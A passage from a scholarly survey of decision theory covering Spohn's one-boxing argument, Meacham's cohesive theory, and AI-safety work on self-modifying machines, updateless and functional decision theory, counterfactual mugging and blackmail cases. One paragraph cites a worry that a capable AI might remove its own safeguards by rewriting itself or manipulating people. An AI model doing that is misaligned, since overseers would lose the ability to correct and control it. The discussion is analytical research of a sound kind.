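The one-box conclusion depends on the changed rule, since the usual one leads to two boxes. Spohn defends the change by arguing that the timing of the decision's other effects makes no difference to the causal structure. Suppose a machine records the woman's brain activity at midnight, and a technician reads the recording either at eleven the next morning or at one in the afternoon. She will drink the toxin at noon, if at all. Under the usual rule, an afternoon reading would leave an arrow from drinking to the reading, which would give her a reason to drink. A morning reading would leave an arrow in the other direction, which would then be cut, so she would have no reason to drink. It would be strange for her choice to depend on the technician's schedule, since drinking doesn't influence the reading in either case.

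Spohn is right that the two cases should be treated alike. He does this by making the reading relevant to the act in both. A more traditional follower of CDT would make it irrelevant in both, which only requires reversing the order of Spohn's two steps. If we first cut the arrows into the act, we remove the arrow from the decision to the act. The decision is then no longer a common cause of the act and the prediction, so deleting it creates no arrow between them. If q is the agent's credence that it has decided on one box, the probability of the million is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) whichever act it considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

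Spohn says his rule is the only way to treat all the decision's effects alike while retaining the information about the common cause. But the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers is over whether an agent choosing between acts should retain that information, so the argument from timing doesn't favor his rule over the traditional procedure.

He gives a more basic reason in 2003. An agent can maximize the expected utility of its decision or that of its act, and when the two conflict, he holds that only the first is rational. The changed rule is there to make the reduced model agree with this. The conflict is easy to see if one separates what the agent has decided from what it does:

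| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Spohn assumes that a decision leads to the corresponding act, so he compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. A two-boxer compares the figures within each row, where taking both boxes is always better by $1,000. For the two-boxer, the best result is to have decided on one box and then take both. Spohn replies that nobody can aim for this, because an agent that plans to take both boxes hasn't decided to take only one.

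That is a good reply to someone who is still deciding, but it is less convincing once the decision has been made. Spohn's own model requires the agent to know which state of mind it is in, a condition he takes from Eells. An agent that knows it has decided on one box knows that it is in the top row. Its act then gives it no further evidence about the prediction, by Eells's own reasoning, since a common cause screens off its effects from one another. Spohn avoids this by removing the agent's self-knowledge along with the decision when he reduces the model. He also has to do something like this for a technical reason. An agent that is certain of its decision gives the other act a probability of zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are normally undefined. But the agent then evaluates its options as if it didn't yet know what it had decided.

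Spohn's formalism can describe one-boxing as maximizing expected utility without backward causation, but it doesn't show that an agent at the boxes should evaluate its decision instead of its act. Evaluating the decision instead of the act is easier to accept in the toxin puzzle, where the woman does so before midnight, while she is still deciding. To extend this reasoning to Newcomb's problem, Spohn has to find a decision that the agent made before the prediction.

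### Committed all along

In the usual story, the agent makes no such decision. It first hears about the boxes when it is standing in front of them, and only then starts to deliberate. Spohn calls this the misleading part of the story. The agent may begin to deliberate then, he says, but it doesn't follow that it begins to be decided then. Perhaps it was committed to taking one box all along, by being rational, and discovers this when it thinks about the problem. He concedes that this sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account, but says it is the only weak part.

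Spohn defends this idea by comparing decisions with beliefs. Most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa, even if they have never considered the question. Spohn thinks that introspection reveals something similar about decisions, since people who reflect on what to do often find that they had already decided. Such states could also plausibly have effects before anyone acts on them. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, which describes a later research project, Spohn observes that people learn about each other's states of mind from gestures, facial expressions and emotions, as well as from actions.

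The comparison works best for choices that follow readily from what a person already wants. Someone who has never been offered $10 to eat a live spider may well have been set against doing so for years. But Newcomb's problem divides people who have studied it for decades, and many of them change their minds. It is hard to believe that they were all committed to one box throughout and that the two-boxers failed to notice.

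Spohn himself is an awkward example for his argument. For more than 20 years he argued in print for taking both boxes, so a predictor who examined him in 1990 would have had good reason to leave the opaque box empty. Suppose his later argument had persuaded him after the prediction but before he reached the boxes. He would have had no earlier commitment to one box to discover, and if the opaque box was empty, taking only that box would have left him with nothing.

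Spohn could say that he was less than fully rational in 1990, and that his theory describes what a fully rational agent would have been committed to. The commitment would then come from rationality itself, and a predictor who knew that an agent was rational could infer it. But this reply assumes that a rational agent would be committed to taking one box, which a two-boxer denies. If taking both boxes is rational, the same predictor will infer that the agent is committed to taking both. The agent's history of rational behavior can't settle which commitment a rational agent would have.

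Spohn's advice to take one box is also of little use to agents who already face the boxes. Those already committed to one box will take it anyway, if their commitment is as firm as he supposes. Agents who weren't committed can't become so in time to affect the prediction, and by his own treatment of late decisions they should take both boxes. His argument does give people a strong reason to become committed one-boxers before they meet a predictor, but causal decision theorists had already accepted that. Spohn adds an account of why a committed one-boxer can rationally take one box when the time comes, even if she hasn't bound herself by any outside means.

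In 2003 Spohn offered a slightly different defense, in which the timing of the decision is up to the agent. He argued that even at the boxes, the agent can regard the decision as one it made long ago, as early as the beginning of its life as a rational being, and that doing so is rational because an early decision has a higher expected utility. But an agent can't change when it decided by regarding the decision differently. In the toxin puzzle, the woman can choose between deciding tonight and deciding tomorrow. At the boxes, whether the agent decided earlier is a fact about the past, like the contents of the opaque box.

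### The missing decision rule

Spohn doesn't offer a complete decision theory. Reflexive models can contain many decisions, made at different times with different beliefs and desires. An agent therefore needs a rule for weighing its present point of view against its later ones. Spohn suggests working backwards from the last decision, as a sophisticated chooser does, while letting the agent settle several acts at once, as a resolute chooser does. He said in 2012 that he didn't know the general rule and thought nobody did.

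Spohn considers this harmless for Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, since each has only one decision and one act, and ordinary maximization of expected utility is enough for the reduced model. That is true once the agent has the right graph. But his argument also relies on the claim that deciding early is better than deciding late, which compares two graphs. He admitted in 2003 that his models couldn't yet represent such a choice, because each assumes a fixed graph. This gap affects the toxin puzzle, where the woman has to choose when to decide, and Newcomb's problem if the agent can also choose when to decide there.

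Spohn later proposed a general rule in *Reflective choice* (2025). The rule adds a second level of evaluation, at which the agent judges how favorable various changes in its beliefs and desires would be. For example, someone might welcome acquiring a taste for good wine but try to prevent an addiction they expect to develop. Spohn argues that neither sophisticated choice nor the usual way of selecting the best strategy can take such judgments into account properly.

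## Self-modification arguments in the AI safety community

Spohn's one-boxer must have been committed to one box before the prediction, and people can't easily commit themselves this way. A machine that can edit its own program could do it by replacing the procedure that would have taken both boxes. People worried about very capable AI systems began to ask which decision procedure such a machine would end up with, and whether the answer shows how anyone ought to choose. Much of their work appeared on LessWrong or came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found.

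### The argument in five steps

Different writers stress different parts of the argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that can rewrite its decision procedure will treat rewriting as one more available act, and will evaluate it using the procedure it has now.
2. A machine that follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem can foresee that it will do better if it first rewrites itself to take one box.
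3. So it will rewrite itself, and will no longer follow CDT.
4. A decision theory that advises its own replacement is defective. Or, more modestly, it won't last in a machine that is able to replace it.
5. So people who design such machines should look for a theory that gives a machine no reason to rewrite itself.

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives the fullest early statement of the argument. It calls a decision procedure "reflectively inconsistent" if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. Yudkowsky describes a machine that uses CDT and can either leave its program alone or add an exception for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor hasn't examined the machine yet, adding the exception works like any other early commitment to taking one box, so CDT alone leads the machine to conclude that it should stop using CDT.

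This assumes that the machine cares only about outcomes. A machine that valued its own way of reasoning above any sum of money would refuse the change. Yudkowsky grants that such a machine would be reflectively consistent, but only trivially.

EDT has the same trouble in a case he calls Newcomb's Soda. Experimenters randomly give people one of two sodas. One soda creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla. Each person then chooses an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavor had drunk the matching soda. When choosing, a follower of EDT values chocolate at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. But if she could commit to a flavor before drinking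 the soda, her commitment would be no evidence about which soda she will get. Committing to vanilla would then be worth $501,000 and to chocolate $500,000, so she would bind herself to vanilla.

### Which problems are fair?

Step 4 can't apply to every problem. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that reads an agent's thoughts and will kill her daughter unless she picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. If she could rewrite herself to choose this way, she should, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational.

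He therefore counts only "decision-determined" problems, in which the outcome depends on what the agent decides, now or later, and on nothing else about the agent. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor doesn't care how people reach their decisions. Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his predictor leaves the box empty for anyone she expects to decide by flipping a coin.

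Yudkowsky then describes an agent called Gloria. In any decision-determined problem, she works out what happens to agents who make each possible decision, then chooses the decision with the best result. No other agent can systematically do better on these problems, so she has no reason to rewrite herself. A CDT agent also has no reason to rewrite itself within a narrower class of problems, in which the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed.

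So the dispute becomes about which class of problems is the proper test of rationality. Joyce had already defended the two-boxer through a character called Rachel. She admits that she wishes she were the type of person who refuses the extra $1,000, because the predictor gives such people better options, but she denies that this is a reason for her to refuse it. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel only wishes she were someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, and doesn't envy one-boxers their genes or their reasoning.

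He is right about what Rachel wishes. But she can still say that her wish comes too late to change what is in the box. Calling the problem fair doesn't answer that objection, because both sides already agreed that one-boxers do better.

### What a CDT machine would turn into

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) reject the suggestion that designers could leave CDT machines to repair themselves, because a CDT machine would make only some of the repairs.

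Suppose the machine rewrites itself at 7 a.m. If the predictor examines it at eight, she reads the new program, so an instruction to take one box causes her to fill the box. If she instead relies on a copy of the program she made at six, nothing the machine writes at seven can influence her forecast, even if she doesn't make it until nine, and the same instruction would only give away $1,000. Under CDT, only the effects of the rewriting count, so the machine gives itself a program that takes one box when the prediction depends on the rewritten machine, and both boxes otherwise. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online reference work, says the moment of rewriting has "magical significance" for this successor.

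Soares and Fallenstein show the same change in CDT's advice to a machine whose preferences stay fixed. The machine will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The payoffs are those in Gauthier's example, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Before the copying, CDT advises the machine to rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT treats the other machine's choice as independent. If that machine cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT advises each machine not to rewrite itself.

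A more worrying case is Retro Blackmail. An AI researcher has a copy of a rich machine's original program and can use it to predict the machine perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost him and the machine at least $150 million each unless the machine pays him $100 million. He hates risk, so he will release it only if he is confident that the machine will pay. The machine can rewrite itself after he gets the copy but before he decides.

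A machine would be safe from blackmail if the researcher could rely on it to rewrite itself to refuse payment. The CDT machine reasons that rewriting itself now can't affect what the researcher learns from its old program, and that if he releases the virus, refusing will cost it $50 million more than paying. It therefore leaves itself unchanged, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that a machine certain of being blackmailed might pay $49 million to avoid a patch that would make it refuse.

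By the standards of CDT, the machine makes no mistake, since it always chooses the act with the best effects. A causal decision theorist could therefore deny that the case reveals a flaw in the machine's reasoning. But if the machine's designer writes the program before the researcher steals it, her choice influences what he finds, so by CDT she should build a machine that refuses to pay. A designer can thus have good reason not to install CDT even if CDT is the correct theory of how she herself should choose.

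### A prediction and a claim about rationality

The first three steps of the argument are a prediction about a certain kind of machine. The prediction could fail if the machine can't edit itself reliably, doesn't expect to meet predictors, or follows CDT only loosely. Soares and Fallenstein call a pure CDT agent impractical, and use it as an idealization of systems that approximate CDT.

The strong form of step 4 is a claim about rationality, and it doesn't follow from the prediction. Parfit accepted that a correct theory could recommend acquiring a disposition to act irrationally. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, Joyce and the philosopher Simon Burgess take a similar view of CDT, holding that it can be rational to change one's decision procedure for future problems and also rational to keep using the old one in problems already under way.

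Yudkowsky and Soares reject this. They expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of action endorses. This is partly a proposal about how to use the word, which Burgess and Joyce can decline. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more directly that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. An agent that behaves this way doesn't need the foresight that commitment takes, or the money it sometimes costs.

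But they say this argument has force because agents who behave this way get more utility. That takes the debate back to "why ain'cha rich?", and so to Schwarz's doubt that arguments from riches can support any theory without begging the question. The self-modification argument doesn't seem to provide independent support for one-boxing.

The modest form of step 4 avoids this difficulty, because designers may want a machine's decision procedure to last whether or not it is the rational one. For example, LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* argues that a system that expects to disagree with its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and that self-modification is risky.

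### Counterfactual mugging

In the cases so far, an agent that sticks to the policy it would have committed to usually ends up better off. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) presents a case in which such an agent ends up worse off. Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a superhuman predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Omega never lies, and nothing else depends on what you do.

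| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A CDT machine that could rewrite itself before Omega examined it would add an instruction to pay. Before the toss, an agent that cares only about money would likewise endorse paying if the coin lands tails. After tails, the same agent is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT does too, because the agent already knows how the coin landed, so paying can't be evidence that it has won $10,000.

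Parfit's hitchhiker gets home before he has to pay, but in counterfactual mugging the agent that pays knows it will get nothing in return. Its willingness to pay would have benefited it only if the coin had landed heads.

The rule under which it pays anyway comes from Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Readers later named it updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision program of an AI. The program takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that may run the decision program in several places, or run something else whose results are logically tied to it. The decision program should return the output that leads to the best overall result, judged by its preferences and its initial weighting of the possible worlds.

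Dai writes out counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind, with heads and tails swapped and a starting balance of $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays when asked ends with nothing after one result and $10,100 after the other, an average of $5,050. An AI that refuses ends with $100 either way. After losing the toss, the AI still gives each result a probability of one half, so it pays. Paying still has the higher average if Omega's predictions are more than 50.5% accurate, provided they are equally accurate for agents that pay and agents that refuse.

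Like Meacham's theory, UDT still lets an agent act on its evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colors of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The best rule is to use the proportion of red balls left in the urn as the probability that the next ball is red, which is the same probability that ordinary updating gives.

Dai's first version chose the best output for the input the program had received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that chooses a whole mapping f from inputs to outputs. Its value is

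EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E is a way the world-programs might run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that they will run that way if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping without using its input, and only then looks up what that mapping assigns to the input it received.

Choosing a whole policy resembles Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which ranks comprehensive strategies using initial credences, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge. They also explain why this isn't enough. An agent that ranks policies by their causal effects will still pay in Retro Blackmail, because no policy it adopts can influence what the researcher learns from an old copy of the agent. The causal form of Meacham's theory has the same weakness when the prediction comes before the agent's birth.

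UDT avoids this by treating the agent's choice as settling what its program outputs wherever anyone runs or predicts that program. Yudkowsky had a similar idea, which he summarized in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Soares and Fallenstein say that Spohn discovered this idea independently. That seems generous, because Spohn's decision node is a particular event in one person's mind and affects the prediction by ordinary causation, whereas an abstract computation can have the same output in two places that have never been in contact.

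Dai's post starts from the programmer's question of what the program should be, and doesn't mention machines that rewrite themselves. A comment below it proposes the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". An agent that already acts on the best policy gains nothing by installing that policy, so UDT seems to offer what step 5 requires.

### Functional decision theory

MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a post announcing an article on functional decision theory (FDT), presents FDT as the institute's proposal for a general-purpose decision theory. FDT keeps the form of CDT, but instead of asking what would happen if she performed a different act, the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output for the same input.

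Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one displays 7,336, so will the other, although neither causes the other's result. They call this connection "subjunctive dependence". An accurate predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure in this way, so FDT recommends taking one box. If a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, the cancer doesn't depend on the procedure's output, so FDT recommends smoking. A follower of CDT who could commit in advance would also treat the two cases differently. She would bind herself to taking one box but would see no point in binding herself not to smoke.

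The formula in Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

Here, s is a state of the world, P is the agent's credences, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" means that the agent supposes that its procedure outputs a and that everything that depends on that output changes to match. The corresponding term in CDT sets only the act.

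The difficulty is that a fixed procedure with a fixed input can have only one output. Supposing that it has another is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent can't avoid them by asking which other procedure it would be best to have. The predictor forecasts what the agent's actual procedure will do, so the agent would still have to imagine that procedure behaving differently.

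*Cheating Death in Damascus* defends FDT without the self-modification argument. It relies on cases where its authors think the right answer is clear, which they don't think is true of Newcomb's problem. In one case, taken from Arif Ahmed, Death perfectly predicts whether you will stay in Damascus, flee to Aleppo, or spend $1 on a coin that will choose for you, but he can't predict how the coin will land. Suppose your life is worth $1,000. Whatever your credence about where Death is, CDT values at least one of the cities at $500 or more, and the coin at 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499, so it recommends not buying the coin. FDT values each city at $0, because Death's prediction would match your choice, and the coin at $499, so it recommends buying the coin. That does look right, and one can accept it without any view about whether machines would modify themselves.

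### Recent versions

Recent work has turned to how to prove that an agent's good properties will last. Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) starts from the worry that a capable AI system may remove its own safeguards, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. Demski calls the persistence of an agent's properties "tiling" and sketches basic results for several versions of UDT. This is the modest form of the argument, since it concerns what a machine would keep and treats stability as something to prove for particular kinds of agent.

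*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the strange recommendations of these theories are easier to accept if they come from a separate consideration, something like "cooperating with your past self", instead of from decision theory. Someone could then agree with CDT about which act has the best effects and still pay Omega. But an agent that wants only money has no obvious reason to cooperate with a past self that can no longer do anything for it, and Nesov's example was designed so that paying brings the agent nothing.

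## The three arguments applied to the same cases

Meacham, Spohn and the AI safety researchers all start with an agent that would gain by committing itself, and each can justify taking one box in some version of Newcomb's problem. But they evaluate different things at different times, so they disagree about other versions, and about cases such as the toxin puzzle and counterfactual mugging.

### What each argument evaluates

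In Meacham's theory, the agent ranks comprehensive strategies by her initial credences, regardless of what she has learned since. The link between a strategy and a prediction can be evidential or causal, depending on the version of the theory.

Spohn evaluates a decision, which is a particular event in the agent's mind. The agent uses the credences it has when it decides, and the decision is relevant to the prediction only if it is one of the prediction's causes.

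In the self-modification argument, a machine evaluates the programs it could install at the moment of rewriting, counting only what the rewriting will cause. Soares and Fallenstein call a machine's preferences together with its causal suppositions an "optimization target". Under CDT this target drifts even if the preferences stay the same, and on their account a CDT machine rewrites itself to stop the drift.

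FDT evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure. The timing of the prediction makes no difference in itself, because the prediction depends subjunctively on the procedure's output, and subjunctive dependence includes causation as a special case. In an example from *Functional Decision Theory*, a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the calculator, and therefore also subjunctively. If the calculator is pink and another one in Tokyo happens to be pink too, neither color depends on the other.

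A CDT agent that sees a full box becomes certain that the box is full and evaluates its acts accordingly. An FDT agent keeps its earlier credences and uses the observation only to pick out which output of its procedure to vary, in this case the response to seeing a full box.

### Seven rules and five cases

The table shows what each rule recommends. In the last three cases, the prediction or scan happens during the agent's life, after the agent has had a chance to commit itself. With transparent boxes, the predictor fills the first box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The entry is for an agent that sees it full. We also assume that the agent doesn't initially expect to meet demons who punish one-boxers. A dagger marks an answer that depends on how one interprets the rule or the case.

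| Rule | Newcomb, later prediction | Newcomb, prediction before birth | Transparent boxes | Toxin puzzle | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CDT | Both | Both | Both | Don't drink | Refuse |
| CDT with binding | One | Both | One | Drink† | Pay |
| Causal cohesive theory | One† | Both | One† | Drink† | Pay† |
| Evidential cohesive theory | One | One | One† | Drink | Pay† |
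| Spohn's CDT | One† | Both | Either† | Drink† | Either† |
| Self-modified CDT | One | Both | One | Drink† | Pay |
| FDT or an updateless rule | One | One† | One | Drink | Pay |

If the prediction comes late enough, only an agent following plain CDT fails to get the million, because it reaches the boxes uncommitted. A CDT agent that can bind or rewrite itself does so before the prediction. Evidential cohesive theory and FDT recommend taking one box without any commitment. Spohn's agent takes one box if its decision helped to cause the prediction. If it first hears of the boxes when it is standing in front of them, it takes one box only if it was committed all along.

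The entry for causal cohesive theory depends on what it means to act in accordance with a strategy. If it only means performing the acts that the strategy assigns, the causal form recommends taking both boxes, because taking one box happens after the prediction and can't influence it. It could also mean having the strategy as a standing rule, which can influence a later prediction. The table's entry is based on this second reading because it better fits Meacham's description of his theory as prescribing what the agent would have bound herself to.

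The entry also depends on which credences count as initial. The agent's literal first credences date from before the prediction, so they favor one box. Ur-priors leave her unsure whether the prediction still lies ahead. If p is her credence that it does, Greene's calculation for Newcomb's problem requires p to be above 0.001. The same method gives different thresholds for other cases. In Spohn's version of the toxin puzzle, the prize is $10,000. Assuming that the illness is as bad as losing $1,000, drinking is the better strategy if

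9,000p > 1,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.1. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average if Omega has yet to make its prediction, and costs $50 on average if it already has. So p must be above 0.01. An agent whose p is 0.05 would therefore take one box and pay Omega, but wouldn't drink the toxin. It is hard to believe that a rational agent's choices should differ in this way for this reason.

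If the prediction comes before the agent's birth, nothing in the agent's life can cause it, so every rule that relies on causation recommends both boxes. The agent's first chance to bind or rewrite itself comes too late to affect the prediction. Spohn's approach can't recommend one box either, because whatever made the prediction accurate must have come before both the prediction and the decision. Eells's graph has this structure, and Spohn agrees that the agent should take both boxes there.

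Evidential cohesive theory still recommends one box. FDT does too if the predictor worked out what the agent's procedure would output. If she instead tested the parents for a gene that tends to produce one-boxers, FDT recommends both boxes, because her forecast doesn't depend on the procedure's output, just as cancer doesn't in the smoking cases. Evidential cohesive theory can still recommend one box, because following a one-boxing strategy is evidence of having the gene.

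With transparent boxes, plain CDT recommends taking both because it evaluates the agent's options using what the agent sees. An agent that bound or rewrote itself before the prediction takes one. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the same point about updateless versions of CDT and EDT, which take one box because committing before the predictor reads the agent's source code is both a cause and a sign of doing well. The causal version takes one box only if the commitment comes before the prediction. Meacham mentions only the evidential forms of his theory as recommending one box here, which makes sense if the prediction might have come before the agent's birth. Even the evidential forms recommend both if the agent's initial credences already include what is in the boxes.

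Spohn's agent could take one box or both. If it decided before the prediction to take only the first box, that decision helped put the million there, and the agent carries it out. If it decides after looking, it knows the million is there, so even a shadow arrow from its act to the prediction gives it no reason to leave the $1,000. This also weakens the idea that the agent might discover at the boxes that it was committed all along. An agent that discovers this when the box is opaque can repeat the calculation and still find that one box is better, but when the boxes are transparent the calculation favors taking both.

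In the toxin puzzle, a follower of plain CDT foresees that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention to drink. Spohn's agent drinks if it decides before midnight, but not if it decides at noon. Binding might win the prize if Kavka's contract allowed it, but someone who is bound to drink might only expect to drink, without intending to. A machine that rewrites its decision procedure has a better claim to the prize, because the new procedure leads it to decide to drink. The contract allows this only if editing one's own decision procedure counts as making up one's mind rather than as an outside arrangement.

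Both forms of cohesive theory recommend drinking, although the causal form does so only if following the strategy produces the intention. This condition is plausibly met for a woman who knows that she follows the theory, because she can foresee that it will recommend drinking. By the theory's standards she also has a reason to drink, which Kavka thought she lacked. FDT recommends drinking too, because the woman is in effect predicting her own choice, and her intention tonight depends on what she expects her decision procedure to output tomorrow.

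In counterfactual mugging, a follower of plain CDT refuses to pay because she knows that the coin landed tails. Agents that bound or rewrote themselves pay if they did so before Omega's prediction and before learning the result of the toss. Cohesive theory recommends paying if the agent's initial credences leave the toss open. Its causal form also requires that the prediction come after the agent's strategy is in place. FDT recommends paying because its calculation still includes what would have happened after heads. Spohn's agent pays if it decided to do so before the prediction. If it decides after learning that the coin landed tails, it refuses, because paying would earn nothing even if the decision caused Omega to predict it.

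### Decision nodes and decision rules

Spohn's graph has a decision that causes both the act and the prediction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* uses a similar structure, but in place of the decision it has a variable for the agent's decision rule, which settles what the agent does for each thing it might observe. In Newcomb's problem, the main arrows are:

- decision rule → act → payoff
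- decision rule → how the predictor predicts → prediction → payoff

In a graph of this shape, the number of boxes to take depends on which variable the agent supposes it can set. CDT sets the act and cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the prediction stays the same. An updateless version of CDT sets the rule, and the prediction changes with it. This version recommends one-boxing without any arrow from the act to the prediction, so it doesn't need Spohn's changed procedure for deleting the decision. The disagreement with two-boxers is then over whether an agent at the boxes can still set its rule, which they deny.

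A decision in Spohn's sense is a state of mind at a particular time, whereas a rule also covers situations that may never arise. The difference matters when the boxes are transparent, because the agent then sees the result of the prediction before choosing. The 2023 graph therefore has an arrow from the prediction to the act. Spohn allows each act only one direct cause, the decision behind it, so anything the agent sees can affect the act only through the decision. A decision made before the prediction can't depend on what the agent sees afterwards. The agent can therefore decide early to take one box whether it is full or empty, but not to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. The second plan is worth $10 more, but adopting it would require redefining the act as carrying out a conditional plan.

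The rule variable also solves a problem about transparent boxes that Meacham handled by excluding some agents from the game. If the prediction depends on the act, and the act depends on seeing the result of the prediction, the arrows in the causal graph form a loop. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* avoids this by making the prediction depend on the rule instead. The predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing a full box, and her forecast can be correct whatever rule the agent follows.

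### Are cohesive theories updateless theories?

The same paper classifies decision theories as updateful or updateless, and as evidential, causal or functional. An updateful theory evaluates acts in light of what the agent has observed, and an updateless one evaluates rules without conditioning on those observations. A functional theory uses a graph of logical dependence instead of physical causation. All three updateless theories recommend taking one box in both the standard and the transparent versions of Newcomb's problem. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code, the updateless evidential and functional theories recommend cooperating, but the updateless causal theory recommends defecting because changing one's own rule has no physical effect on the twin's.

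Sylvester Kollin has proposed that causal cohesive theory is basically updateless CDT and that evidential cohesive theory is basically updateless EDT. He has also proposed that a cohesive theory based on Spohn's version of CDT would be close to UDT or FDT.

The comparison with updateless CDT holds if following a strategy means having it as a standing rule. If it only means performing a series of acts, the causal form sets the wrong variable and misses the strategy's effect on the prediction. The two theories also differ in how they settle the agent's starting probabilities. Someone who draws a graph of a case stipulates them, whereas Meacham has to say which credences count as initial, and the threshold for p comes from that choice.

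The match with updateless EDT is closer, since both condition on a whole strategy or rule and ignore what the agent has since observed. If this match holds, evidential cohesive theory can give most of the same recommendations as FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. Evidential cohesive theory can recommend cooperating with a twin without an account of logical dependence, as long as one agent's strategy is good evidence about the other's.

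Kollin's comparison with FDT is less convincing, although the combination it describes makes sense. Spohn identifies an event that can influence a prediction, but his agent evaluates that event using its current credences, so the agent may take both transparent boxes or refuse to pay Omega. Meacham's causal form uses earlier credences but doesn't explain how a strategy influences anything before the agent acts on it. An agent that combined the two approaches would rank strategies by its initial credences and count everything that deciding on a strategy would cause. It would agree with FDT in four of the five cases in the table, provided it decided early enough.

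They would still disagree about a prediction made before the agent's birth, because a decision can't cause anything that happened before it. They would also disagree about a twin that already exists when the agent decides, and about Retro Blackmail, where the researcher uses an old copy of the machine's program. FDT covers these cases because the same computation can run in several places. Neither Meacham nor Spohn has an account of this logical dependence. One could add it by replacing Spohn's decision with the output of a computation, but then he could no longer claim to use only ordinary causes.

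FDT's advantage here depends on subjunctive dependence, a notion that nobody has fully worked out. *Functional Decision Theory* calls finding the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. For updateless CDT, an experimenter could in principle assign decision rules to similar agents at random and record how they fare, but no one can yet describe an experiment that would show what happens when a computation has a different output. FDT's recommendation is clear enough in simple cases, such as exact copies, but it is much less clear how closely a predictor must imitate the agent's reasoning before her forecast depends on the agent's procedure.

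### Agents who can bind themselves and agents who cannot

CDT with binding and self-modified CDT have the same entries throughout the table, but Meacham's argument is about agents who cannot bind themselves, while the self-modification argument is about machines that can.

A follower of CDT would bind herself if she could. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne take this to show that CDT isn't to blame for what happens to agents who can't bind themselves. Yudkowsky takes it to show that CDT fails to endorse itself. Meacham argues that what she would do if she could bind herself doesn't settle whether CDT gives good advice to someone who can't.

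Meacham's objection is also a problem for the self-modification argument. A machine that can rewrite itself before the prediction has an option that an unprepared person at the boxes lacks. The machine should install a one-boxing program, but it doesn't follow that the person should take one box. That conclusion requires the further premise that an agent should act as if it had made the commitment it would have wanted to make. Cohesive theory is one way to make this premise precise, but the premise doesn't follow from the fact that machines would rewrite themselves.

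Spohn's argument falls between the binding and self-modification arguments. His agent has no external way to bind itself, but it can make a decision in advance and not reopen it. Schwarz says that a person who has truly bound herself is like an automaton. Spohn's agent doesn't decide again at the boxes either, but it still acts for its own reasons. A machine that has modified itself may still deliberate at the boxes, using its new procedure. We can therefore ask whether the machine's choice there is rational, but we can't ask this about a person who has bound herself, because she has no choice left to make.

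None of this supports taking one box when the prediction came before the agent existed, because a CDT agent wouldn't commit itself to one box in that case even if it could. Anyone who thinks the agent should still take one box needs a separate argument that evidence or logical dependence matters even without causation.

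## Objections to choosing what one would have bound oneself to

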